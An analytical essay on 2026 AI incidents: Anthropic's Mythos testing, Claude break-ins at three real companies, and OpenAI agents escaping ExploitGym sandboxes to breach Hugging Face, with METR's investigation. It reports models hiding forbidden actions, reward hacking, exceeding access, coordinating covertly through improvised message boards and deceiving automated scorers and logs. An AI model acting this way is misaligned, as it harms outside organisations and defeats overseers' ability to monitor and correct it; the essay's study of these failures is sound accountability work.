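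| Taking actions it seemed to recognise as forbidden, then hiding them | Earlier versions; no clear case in the final one | Under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing; clear cases in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting flaws in software and reporting them as discoveries | Earlier versions; no clear case in the final one | Under 0.0002% of completions |
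| Sharing confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open | Earlier versions and the final one | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Trying to manipulate an AI judge that had rejected its work | An earlier version | Fewer than 10 cases |

In one case of concealment, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method. Instead of admitting this, it worked out its own answer and reasoned that the result must not look too accurate. In another, it edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during these episodes and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Other cases look more like carelessness. When a researcher asked the model to stop one test running on a server, it also stopped everyone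 else's similar tests, despite specific warnings to be careful.

The low percentages are averages over mostly uneventful work. Anthropic found that the model most often tried to get round restrictions when it lacked the access a task required, or when a fault stopped it from working. The chance of misconduct in those situations must be higher than the average, and they are the situations that matter for containing a model.

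Anthropic had tried to find such problems in advance. For the first time, it held a new model back from its internal programming tools for 24 hours while staff tested it. They found no sign of coherent harmful goals, and wide internal use began on 24 February. The worst incidents came later. Anthropic admitted that the review had not put the model under enough pressure in long tasks, and that it had seen loosely similar reward hacking in training but had not known how far this behaviour would carry over to real use. It then adjusted the training several times and considers the final version greatly improved, but says the tendencies "do not appear to be completely absent".

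### How the request disappeared

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) opened by saying that the model had accessed the internet "without authorisation", and mentioned only in the next paragraph that testers had told it to attempt an escape. An article on the Chinese portal NetEase said of the escape and the email, "No one told it to do this." *Yapay zeka kaçtı* ("The AI escaped"), a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, omitted the instruction. It gave the email's message as "I'm out!" and said the model escaped through a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Neither detail appears in Anthropic's account of the incident.

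Specialists also left out the request to escape. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) wrote that the model "escaped a constrained environment" and then publicised its success. A reader of their summary would count the escape itself as misconduct. The omission does not affect their main argument, which is that the 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour, so policymakers should rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring afterwards.

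Leaving out the request makes a test that Anthropic arranged look like an accidental loss of control. It also gives the reader less reason to notice the posting, which Anthropic had not arranged. NetEase's sentence would have been accurate if it had described the training episodes.

### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Sözcü also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, halted the general release when he saw the model's uncontrollable power. Anthropic gave a narrower reason, saying the decision was largely due to the model's hacking skill. Partners in its Project Glasswing programme could use the model only for cybersecurity work. In a footnote, Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, had not required the restriction.

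Anthropic gave up revenue by not putting its most capable model on general sale, which is fairly good evidence that it took misuse seriously. The decision is weaker evidence of concern about the model's own conduct, because Anthropic's staff used the model widely, often with more autonomy and less supervision than they had given earlier ones. The company urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do hard-to-reverse damage. But it judged the model's potential, especially for defence, "sufficient to justify the seemingly-manageable risks that its behavior can pose", which is an unusually plain statement from a company that it has foreseen a side effect and accepted it.

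Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that the clients chose to climb, whereas most people affected by AI are more like passengers on an aircraft. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's acceptance of the risk, because its staff and partners could decide whether to use the model, but anyone whose systems it might reach by mistake had no such choice.

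The restriction was temporary for models of this class. By summer, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking, while partners had access to Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards. One would expect this if the lack of adequate safeguards had been a real reason for the restriction in April.

### Are such stories good publicity?

Some critics think that AI companies welcome frightening stories because the stories advertise how powerful their products are. *The Anthropic scam?*, a newsletter essay from The AI Commons, points out that Anthropic asked for the escape and then used its success to promote Project Glasswing. It argues that panic is profitable and that restricting access protects the company from competition. Futurism said the restricted release might be either responsible or clever hype. The sceptics' claims also need checking. The forum user grahamperrin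 found that one widely shared attack on the launch had credited an Anthropic researcher with another group's work, and that this had made an article in The Register misleading.

The AI Commons is right that a company can gain from admitting to such an incident. A model that can get out of a secured computer sounds like one that can do difficult work, and the admission makes the company look honest. The detail about the sandwich slightly supports the critics, because it has no value to a safety researcher, but Anthropic included it in a footnote and journalists repeated it.

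Disclosure also has drawbacks, some of them easy to underestimate. For example, a company that admits to knowing something may then have a duty to act on it. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, which commends Anthropic for its openness about earlier misbehaviour by Claude, includes a story from Bell Labs in 1977. An engineer had worked out how to count the money that callers put into pay phones for calls that didn't go through. His manager told everyone never to mention it, because state regulators might have made the phone companies hand the money over.

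Anthropic faced a consequence of this kind in October 2026, when it disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police during a test. Officers had treated the tip as spam. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and a spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission said that immediate disclosure was "not optional". It is hard to see how the incident could have served as advertising.

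Embarrassing details are therefore better evidence of candour than impressive ones. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its model could not escape one sandbox and that a review had missed the worst behaviour. A company interested only in promotion would have had little reason to include either. It also matters whether a company lets outsiders check its account and corrects it even when the correction is unflattering. Evidence of promotion would include internal messages showing that the company chose incidents for their news value, or failures it concealed because they made its models look stupid.

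An account can be both candid and promotional. Even if Anthropic's publicists were delighted with the escape, that would have given them a motive to tell the story, but not necessarily to want the misconduct in it. Anthropic's changes to training are evidence that it wanted less of that misconduct. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later described further evidence. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after the model began gaming its rewards, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

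### The three companies

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during six test runs. Anthropic had searched 141,006 of its runs for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

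The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. Anthropic's prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) and *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) presented this as an escape, but Anthropic said the models had not deliberately tried to get out.

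The three models behaved quite differently once there were signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

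Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was 2026.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

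Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble, and notified its partner and the organisations four days later. In Fortune (2026), the security researcher Charlie Eriksen called the quick disclosure encouraging but worried that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the number of incidents to four, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

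### How much the configuration error explains

If the connection had been closed, none of the three break-ins would have happened. The error also explains why the models at first took real companies for fictional ones, since such exercises often contain realistic details. The prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access, but it didn't forbid the model to use the internet or limit where it could look. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write such limits as instructions. It also asks them to check that each exercise can be solved, because a model that can't reach its intended target tends to look for another, as Opus 4.7 and the research model both did.

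In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the models' aims or conduct). The Next Web put it more strongly, writing that the environment "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". That explanation is incomplete for Opus 4.7, which stopped believing the environment in every run but carried on. A soldier who is mistakenly given live ammunition for an exercise isn't to blame for his first shot, but he is if he keeps firing after he sees that someone is hurt. The research model's decision to stop shows that the open connection did not make continuing inevitable. The comparison between the models is only rough, as Anthropic cautions, because they were working on different exercises.

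The UK AI Security Institute provided a better test of the explanation in August 2026, because it had given models internet access deliberately rather than by mistake. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs (about 8%). That rate can't be compared with Anthropic's own figure of six runs in 141,006, because Anthropic did not say how many of those runs had an open connection. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards against hacking, had taken a series of unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. Meta and Google have made similar reports about their own models, which makes it less likely that the problem is specific to Claude.

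In a further case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Mythos Preview itself met an error in a university's public analysis tool during an evaluation, found a flaw in the university's server, and used it to finish its calculations. Anthropic considers this and the other incidents it disclosed in October much less serious than the break-ins. They still fit the pattern it described in April, in which a model works round an obstacle when it should have stopped.

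Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. On 31 August, it said that the incidents also reflected two faults in the models: reasoning that protected a convenient belief, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a September assessment, it confirmed both and announced that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, would investigate with access to transcripts and staff. These changes are among the best evidence of the company's candour because they made it look worse.

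The faults may have come partly from training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors. To test the effect of such tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's released models did. This supports the suspicion that rewarding cheating contributed to the real incidents, though Anthropic doesn't claim it was the only cause.

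### The escape and the break-ins on the five questions

Anthropic wanted Mythos Preview to attempt the escape, and the model did. There is no sign that Anthropic wanted it to publish its method, hide forbidden actions or attack real companies. Training probably rewarded some ways of getting around barriers, since Anthropic classed the unrequested network bypasses as reward hacking. By April Anthropic knew that its models sometimes ignored limits, and it accepted a reduced risk of this when it kept using Mythos Preview and shared the model with partners.

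The July break-ins were foreseeable because Anthropic had already described the recklessness behind them. Yet it ran hacking tests without the usual safeguards and relied largely on one barrier it had not checked. When it discovered the break-ins, it stopped the tests, told the victims it could reach and strengthened its monitoring. In October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The configuration error explains how the models reached real companies, but Anthropic's later findings better explain why some of them kept going.

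## What training rewarded before the Hugging Face intrusion

Anthropic searched its records for break-ins because OpenAI had just disclosed a larger one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. Running as agents, the models escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and copied some private data. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI called the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

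The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called the flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off the filters and other safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that it did not plan to release. The research model carried out most of the intrusion.

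An evaluation measures a model without changing its weights, so the July test can't have taught the agents anything lasting. Any habits they brought to it came from earlier training. Willison (2026) suspected this in early August, writing that the involvement of a model still in training was "key to understanding what went wrong". The training runs that produced the research model had begun in May and June, and OpenAI searched its records of them for earlier forms of the same behaviour.

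### Cheating that earned a reward

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw in this setup, obtained the original and copied it into its answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report, quotes the agent's written reasoning: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." The answer matched, so the agent earned a high reward, which made this kind of behaviour more likely.

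OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the runs that led to the research model. Most of it was much simpler than this, such as looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. The company says it has repaired the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. If so, this is good evidence that it didn't want them, since a company that did would have left the faulty tasks alone. But OpenAI identified the copied software only when it investigated the intrusion, so it could not have repaired that fault earlier.

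### Probing the surrounding systems

Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time. It couldn't set the time through the site, so it explored the machine it was running on, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time from there. It earned a reward for this too.

According to OpenAI, such probing was especially common when a tool or internet access was missing or didn't work as expected. The company tries to fix faulty tasks, but says its training runs are too large to ensure that every problem has a proper solution. On a faulty task, even an unreliable workaround earns more reward on average than stopping, as in the earlier worked example.

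OpenAI has shown that probing became more frequent over part of one training run behind the research model, and that some of it earned a reward. This is good but incomplete evidence that reward caused the increase, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without the faulty tasks. Some of the increase may reflect growing skill, since exploring a machine is more useful to a model that can do more with it. In its shorter account, OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. Anthropic had a slightly stronger basis for its own suspicion about faulty tasks, because it had tested their effect on a separate model.

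### Persistence and the unsolved tasks

OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent. The technical report describes it as trained "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration, among other capabilities". The model rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer it worked, the more it turned to methods that broke the rules.

Many of the tasks may have had no proper solution. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 (about 22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as one of the others to come up there (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). This strongly suggests that the trouble began with agents that were stuck.

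ExploitGym's creators put the share of impossible tasks even higher, at roughly 30–40%, or about 270 to 360 tasks. The gap may exist because OpenAI's scoring program checked only whether the flag was right, not how the agent had obtained it, so a model could have "solved" an impossible task by cheating. But the creators' figure is an estimate, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm the reason for the gap.

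OpenAI also compared agents by reasoning effort, meaning how much text they could produce while working on a problem. Some had far larger allowances than any customer gets. Participation in the message board rose with reasoning effort, and agents with very large allowances drove most of the incident. An agent with a small, constant chance of breaking rules at each step will break them more often if it takes more steps, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model more willing to break rules. Either way, a company that sells long-running agents would see them break rules more often.

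### Notes between agents

OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams. A model can start a few helpers, divide a task among them and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI intended the agents in ExploitGym to work alone and did not give them this tool.

Agents had already begun communicating with one another during training. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note in a shared software store, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI found the same pattern elsewhere in its records. One agent would write something down, often just as a reminder to itself, and another would find it, infer that other agents were present and start to cooperate.

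This was rare. In the run that OpenAI examined most closely, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI believes that the behaviour began as a generalisation from the official teamwork, and says that training then reinforced it. Such a generalisation is plausible, because a model that has often earned rewards by cooperating might well look for partners when it has no official way to reach them. OpenAI has not reported testing the idea by training a similar model without the collaboration tool. *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (Huckins, 2026) summarises the technical report as showing that the models were "inadvertently trained to cheat and to communicate". "Inadvertently" is right for the cheating, but OpenAI deliberately taught its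 models to communicate, though it did not expect them to do it in this way.

In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store after an outage, which erased the agents' messages. On 8 July, agents in the new test created two message boards within hours of each other. According to METR, the agent that started the more important one didn't know about the other, and worked out the idea for itself in its written reasoning: "Could communicate via cache names!" It seems to have invented the idea rather than remembered it. But training could still have given the agents a tendency to think of it without any memory of earlier messages, and deleting those messages wouldn't remove that tendency. The fact that two agents had the idea independently on the same day is slight evidence for a trained tendency, although with tens of thousands of agents running, even a rare idea may occur more than once.

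### What a different prompt changed

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to under 1% of its original level when the model ran with the system prompt and software of an OpenAI product. The technical report identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex in another. The product's system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, whereas the research prompts were short and generic.

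A few words of instruction had a similarly large effect in *ImpossibleBench*. Drew Breunig's essay *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* cites an Anthropic system card in which a short instruction reduced reward hacking by Claude Opus 4.1 from 52% to 18%.

The result supports OpenAI's claim that conditions in its laboratory did not resemble those in its products. It also shows that training had not made the model break out regardless of its instructions. But OpenAI reports only the proportional reduction, not the rate itself, and even a very low rate may be too high. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would attack an outside system under the research prompt. A hundredfold reduction would still leave 10, and in July one agent's discovery was often enough to set hundreds of others to work.

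### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at the company. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. One can't tell how much more inclined the research model was to join without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

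Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and a few that held back from particular steps. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would manipulate a real person. No agent tried to alert a human to the attack, and only three to six seem to have considered reporting any misconduct.

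These findings rule out an innocent explanation, that the agents generally mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise, as some of Anthropic's models had apparently done with their targets. Training may have taught the agents that such an attack was wrong, but it had not taught them to stop for that reason.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce a correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had got the flag. Much of their later work went into fooling that check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked, rather than to find answers. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check and they could already have got full marks.

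METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though METR warns that the two were often hard to separate. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Acting on either motive is cheating, but the difference matters when judging what OpenAI might have wanted, because a developer may want a model that finds an existing answer instead of working it out again, but no developer wants one that deceives the program scoring it.

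The agents' attempts at concealment also look like a product of their training. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful tests of this. Both investigations found that the agents were nearly always trying to deceive an automatic check, and very rarely a person. Programs of this kind normally decide the reward in training. The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer that could read their whole transcript would have seen it. METR suggests that they may have learned not to worry about this, because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning. METR also says they may have got their idea of the scorer from the ExploitGym paper.

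Reward less obviously explains why some agents ended their own runs, or risked breaking them, to give others information about the scorer. Many thought they had little to lose, because they believed seeing a flag by the wrong route had already disqualified them. But agents also wrote about helping their "peers" when their own task would not benefit. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training agents to collaborate could explain why they accepted work from one another. An agent that has learned to help with a larger task might treat a request from an unfamiliar agent the same way, though neither investigation tested this.

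### How far the outside investigation reaches

METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, along with the earlier incidents in training, the company's safeguards and its response. OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that METR read come from those days.

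The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught them making errors, thought they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and could not rule out that they had been deceptive. It also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

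OpenAI could remove anything from METR's report that was not already public. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. One of the noted removals concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, the subject on which outside evidence would be most useful. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It says that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text.

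None of this gives much reason to doubt the main findings about July, which rest on a very large body of messages and often embarrass OpenAI. There is more reason to doubt the training explanation, because it comes only from OpenAI, which had an interest in making the causes sound accidental. But OpenAI also admitted to rewarding some of the behaviour, an admission it could have left out.

### When is a shortcut cheating?

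OpenAI acknowledges that finding "hidden efficiencies and shortcuts" can be just what it wants from an intelligent agent, which makes it hard to say where cheating begins.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent searches the project's history, finds that someone fixed the same bug a year ago, and restores that fix. The programmer would be pleased, but in a test of whether the agent can fix bugs by itself, the same search would be cheating. An automatic check of the finished program can't distinguish the two cases, because the result is identical and only the purpose of the task has changed. Anthropic had the same difficulty judging how Claude Opus 4.5 got around an airline's rules.

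OpenAI's position is more awkward than that of Kerr's insurance company, which never wanted its clerks to overpay. OpenAI does want its models to look for easier routes, but some of the routes it wants earn the same reward as some it doesn't. If it rewarded only the approved method, it would lose useful solutions that nobody had thought of. DeepSeek left R1-Zero free to find its own way of reasoning to avoid that loss.

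Still, the boundary is harder to draw in some cases than in others. Reading a project's history is a borderline case, but taking administrator rights to change the time on a post is not, and neither is getting into a hidden program that the task was designed to keep out of reach. In the hidden program case, the agent wrote that there might be a problem. OpenAI could have learned from this reasoning that the task was faulty, and withdrawn the task without training the model on the reasoning. The difficulty of borderline cases therefore explains why some cheating earned rewards, but it doesn't explain the cases OpenAI chose to describe nearly as well.

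### Did OpenAI build what attacked Hugging Face?

Breunig argues that the press overlooks how laboratories have trained models to persist, to write things down as they reason, and to coordinate. He found the attack surprising, "but the capabilities were deliberately cultivated". As an example, he points out that OpenAI promoted GPT-5.6's ability to divide work among several agents at once. In *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate*, he writes that when hundreds of agents found that they could exchange messages, only their choice of channel was surprising.

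OpenAI's technical report supports what he says about persistence and coordination. It is better evidence than the job listing he relies on because it describes the model that led the attack. But his list of designed abilities leaves out what led the agents to use them for an intrusion. He says that the software "followed instructions", but METR found that the agents went to enormous lengths to get round clear instructions about which flaw to use. OpenAI had not set out to teach its models to disregard a limit or deceive a scorer. To the extent that training taught them this, it did so through rewards that the company says it gave by mistake.

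| What OpenAI wanted from training | What it says training also reinforced | What agents did in July |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient shortcuts | Copying a hidden answer | Worked out the flags and tried to fool the scorer |
| Persistence on long, hard tasks | Probing the machine when a tool was missing | Left their sandboxes |
| Teamwork through an official tool | Exchanging data through improvised channels | Shared other people's login credentials on a message board |

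Breunig could reply that the first two columns describe the same traits. He quotes a post that OpenAI published in July about a new long-running model. When earlier models hit a barrier, they stopped and went back to the user. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI attributed both its useful work and its escapes to "that same persistence". If persistence can't exist without a tendency to push through barriers, it makes little sense to say that OpenAI wanted only the persistence.

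The production prompt is the best evidence that a model can be persistent without attacking outside systems. Under that prompt, the rate of such attacks fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. If the model still worked as long and as well on its task, OpenAI could have persistence without the intrusions, and wanting the persistence didn't mean wanting the intrusions. OpenAI hasn't said how well the model performed under that prompt, so this is likely but not proven.

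An editor might hire stubborn reporters, teach them to share leads and pay a bonus for every scoop without asking how they got it. If several of them then broke into a minister's office together, she could honestly say that she didn't intend the burglary, and she would probably wish it had never happened. Her critics could accept that and still honestly say that she chose the stubbornness and the teamwork, and that her bonuses had already rewarded smaller trespasses. They would disagree with her only if she claimed that the burglary had nothing to do with how she ran the paper.

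OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended", and in the same report it says that it trained them for persistence and collaboration and rewarded some cheating. Nothing public suggests that anyone at the company wanted an attack on Hugging Face, which gave OpenAI neither a better test result nor anything it could use. The attack and its outcome were therefore unintended, although OpenAI sought the persistence and teamwork behind them.

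OpenAI is less convincing when it calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI itself had chosen to make the models persistent. Impossible tasks were not rare either, since its models had never solved 22% of the problems in the test. If 20,000 agents had shared the tasks evenly, about 4,400 would have faced one of those problems. OpenAI had put many determined agents in a position where they could succeed only by cheating, although the particular chain of discoveries that led to Hugging Face was surely hard to predict.

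### What OpenAI aimed at and what it rewarded

OpenAI tried to build models that persist, find shortcuts and work in teams, and it used them to measure hacking ability. There is no public evidence that it intended them to cheat, escape the sandbox or attack another company. OpenAI says its training rewarded some cheating and some probing of surrounding systems, and reinforced unauthorised communication. The intrusion earned no additional reward. Whether the company accepted these tendencies as a side effect or failed to notice them depends on what its staff had seen before July.

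## What OpenAI knew before the intrusion and did after it

OpenAI's agents began misusing an internal store of software packages nearly three months before they broke into Hugging Face. The store let agents install packages without connecting to the internet. Staff noticed some of the misuse on at least three occasions. Whether OpenAI accepted or overlooked its models' behaviour depends on what those staff saw, whom they told and what they decided. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own technical report. METR could not check this part of the account because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents.

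### From the first stray file to the alarm of 19 July

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first stray file to the store | No public sign that anyone noticed |
| 8–13 May | Tried to attack the store, then left notes there and found one another's | No public sign that anyone noticed |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
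| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the store and blocked the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
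| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No public sign that anyone noticed |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face |

The trouble on 8 May began with a training task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. An agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents but had no internet access, so it tried to trick the store into fetching them. The attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had made this kind of trick work, partly by sharing information in their notes. On the same day, in a separate workload, agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that people had exposed online. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a relay to the wider internet. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion, and does not say that anyone noticed it at the time.

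OpenAI also doesn't say which team saw the message board in May, or whether that team told anyone. This matters because the company was then training the models that led to the one behind most of the intrusion. Someone who understood the problem in May could have repaired the faulty tasks or withheld the rewards, but stopping a test at the end of June came too late for either.

### The decision of 27 June

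The alert of 27 June concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI may have had an understandable reason for not stopping the test, since a security alarm is not very surprising during a hacking test. But the responders had already traced the alarm to its cause, and nothing in the test called for agents to exchange messages or to use the store as a way into the network. Stopping would also have set OpenAI back fairly little, since it could have run the test again later.

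The alert came a day after agents had taken administrator control of the store and two days before they first ran their own programs on it. Stopping the agents then would have interrupted the takeover. It might not have prevented the July intrusion, because the models could have behaved the same way in the next test, but an inquiry into why agents were writing to one another might have prevented it.

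On-call staff are employed to make such judgements for the company. On French's account of corporate decisions, their advice was therefore more than a private opinion, even if no executive heard about it. OpenAI accepted that day that its agents would go on breaking rules inside its own network, which is much less than accepting an attack on someone else's network.

### The restart of 7 July

The store failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an account that agents had created, unauthorised plug-ins that could run commands, and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt it, removed a login that many workloads shared, and blocked the routes that agents had used. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

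Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The tests had been running for about a day at most.

OpenAI says the agents escaped in July through a separate, previously unknown flaw, which fairly answers any charge that it left a known flaw unrepaired. But agents had found another unknown flaw in the same software in June, so a careful company would have expected them to be able to find more. OpenAI had repaired the flaws without addressing the agents' habit of looking for them. It could have delayed the tests until the agents no longer depended on the store, which it removed from that research environment later in July.

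### What the leaders knew

According to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time of the outage. This statement does not cover the leaders who ran the research. It also does not mean that the incident leaders were unaware of the takeover, which had led OpenAI to take down a shared service and rebuild it.

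Responders had linked the message board to ExploitGym eight days before others investigated the outage, so the relevant knowledge was already in the company. OpenAI's leaders could honestly say that they did not know about the link, but they could have found out by asking their staff how the outage had come about.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The May observation probably looks clearer now than it did then. Hindsight matters less for 27 June, when responders already knew about both the message board and the route into the network.

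OpenAI may have lacked a rule for such cases. An ordinary security team checks whether an outsider has got in, and here no outsider had. OpenAI now says that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is writing a separate procedure for such misbehaviour. This suggests poor organisation more than leaders ignoring warnings they had heard. But a company that trains agents to be persistent and tests their hacking ability is responsible for making sure such warnings reach somebody who can act on them.

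### What the ExploitGym paper had shown

OpenAI also had notice from the test's creators. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) was published in May, a month before the alert, and two of its authors worked at OpenAI. It counted an attack as a success only if the agent captured the flag by using the assigned flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but had only 120 successes, so it captured the other 90 (43%) some other way. Claude Mythos Preview did the same for 69 of its 226 flags (31%).

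Usually, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw could not be exploited and looked for entirely new ways to attack the program. The paper also warned that some flaws in the test might be impossible to exploit. Anyone who read both points had reason to expect that a persistent agent would try something else if its task was impossible.

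But the detours in the paper were attacks on the test's own target. Wang and colleagues did not report agents escaping into their employers' networks, and they presented the detours as an important sign of ability, not as a danger. A reader could reasonably have expected agents to ignore the assigned flaw without expecting them to attack the software store. The paper is good evidence that cheating in general was foreseeable, but weaker evidence that the escape was.

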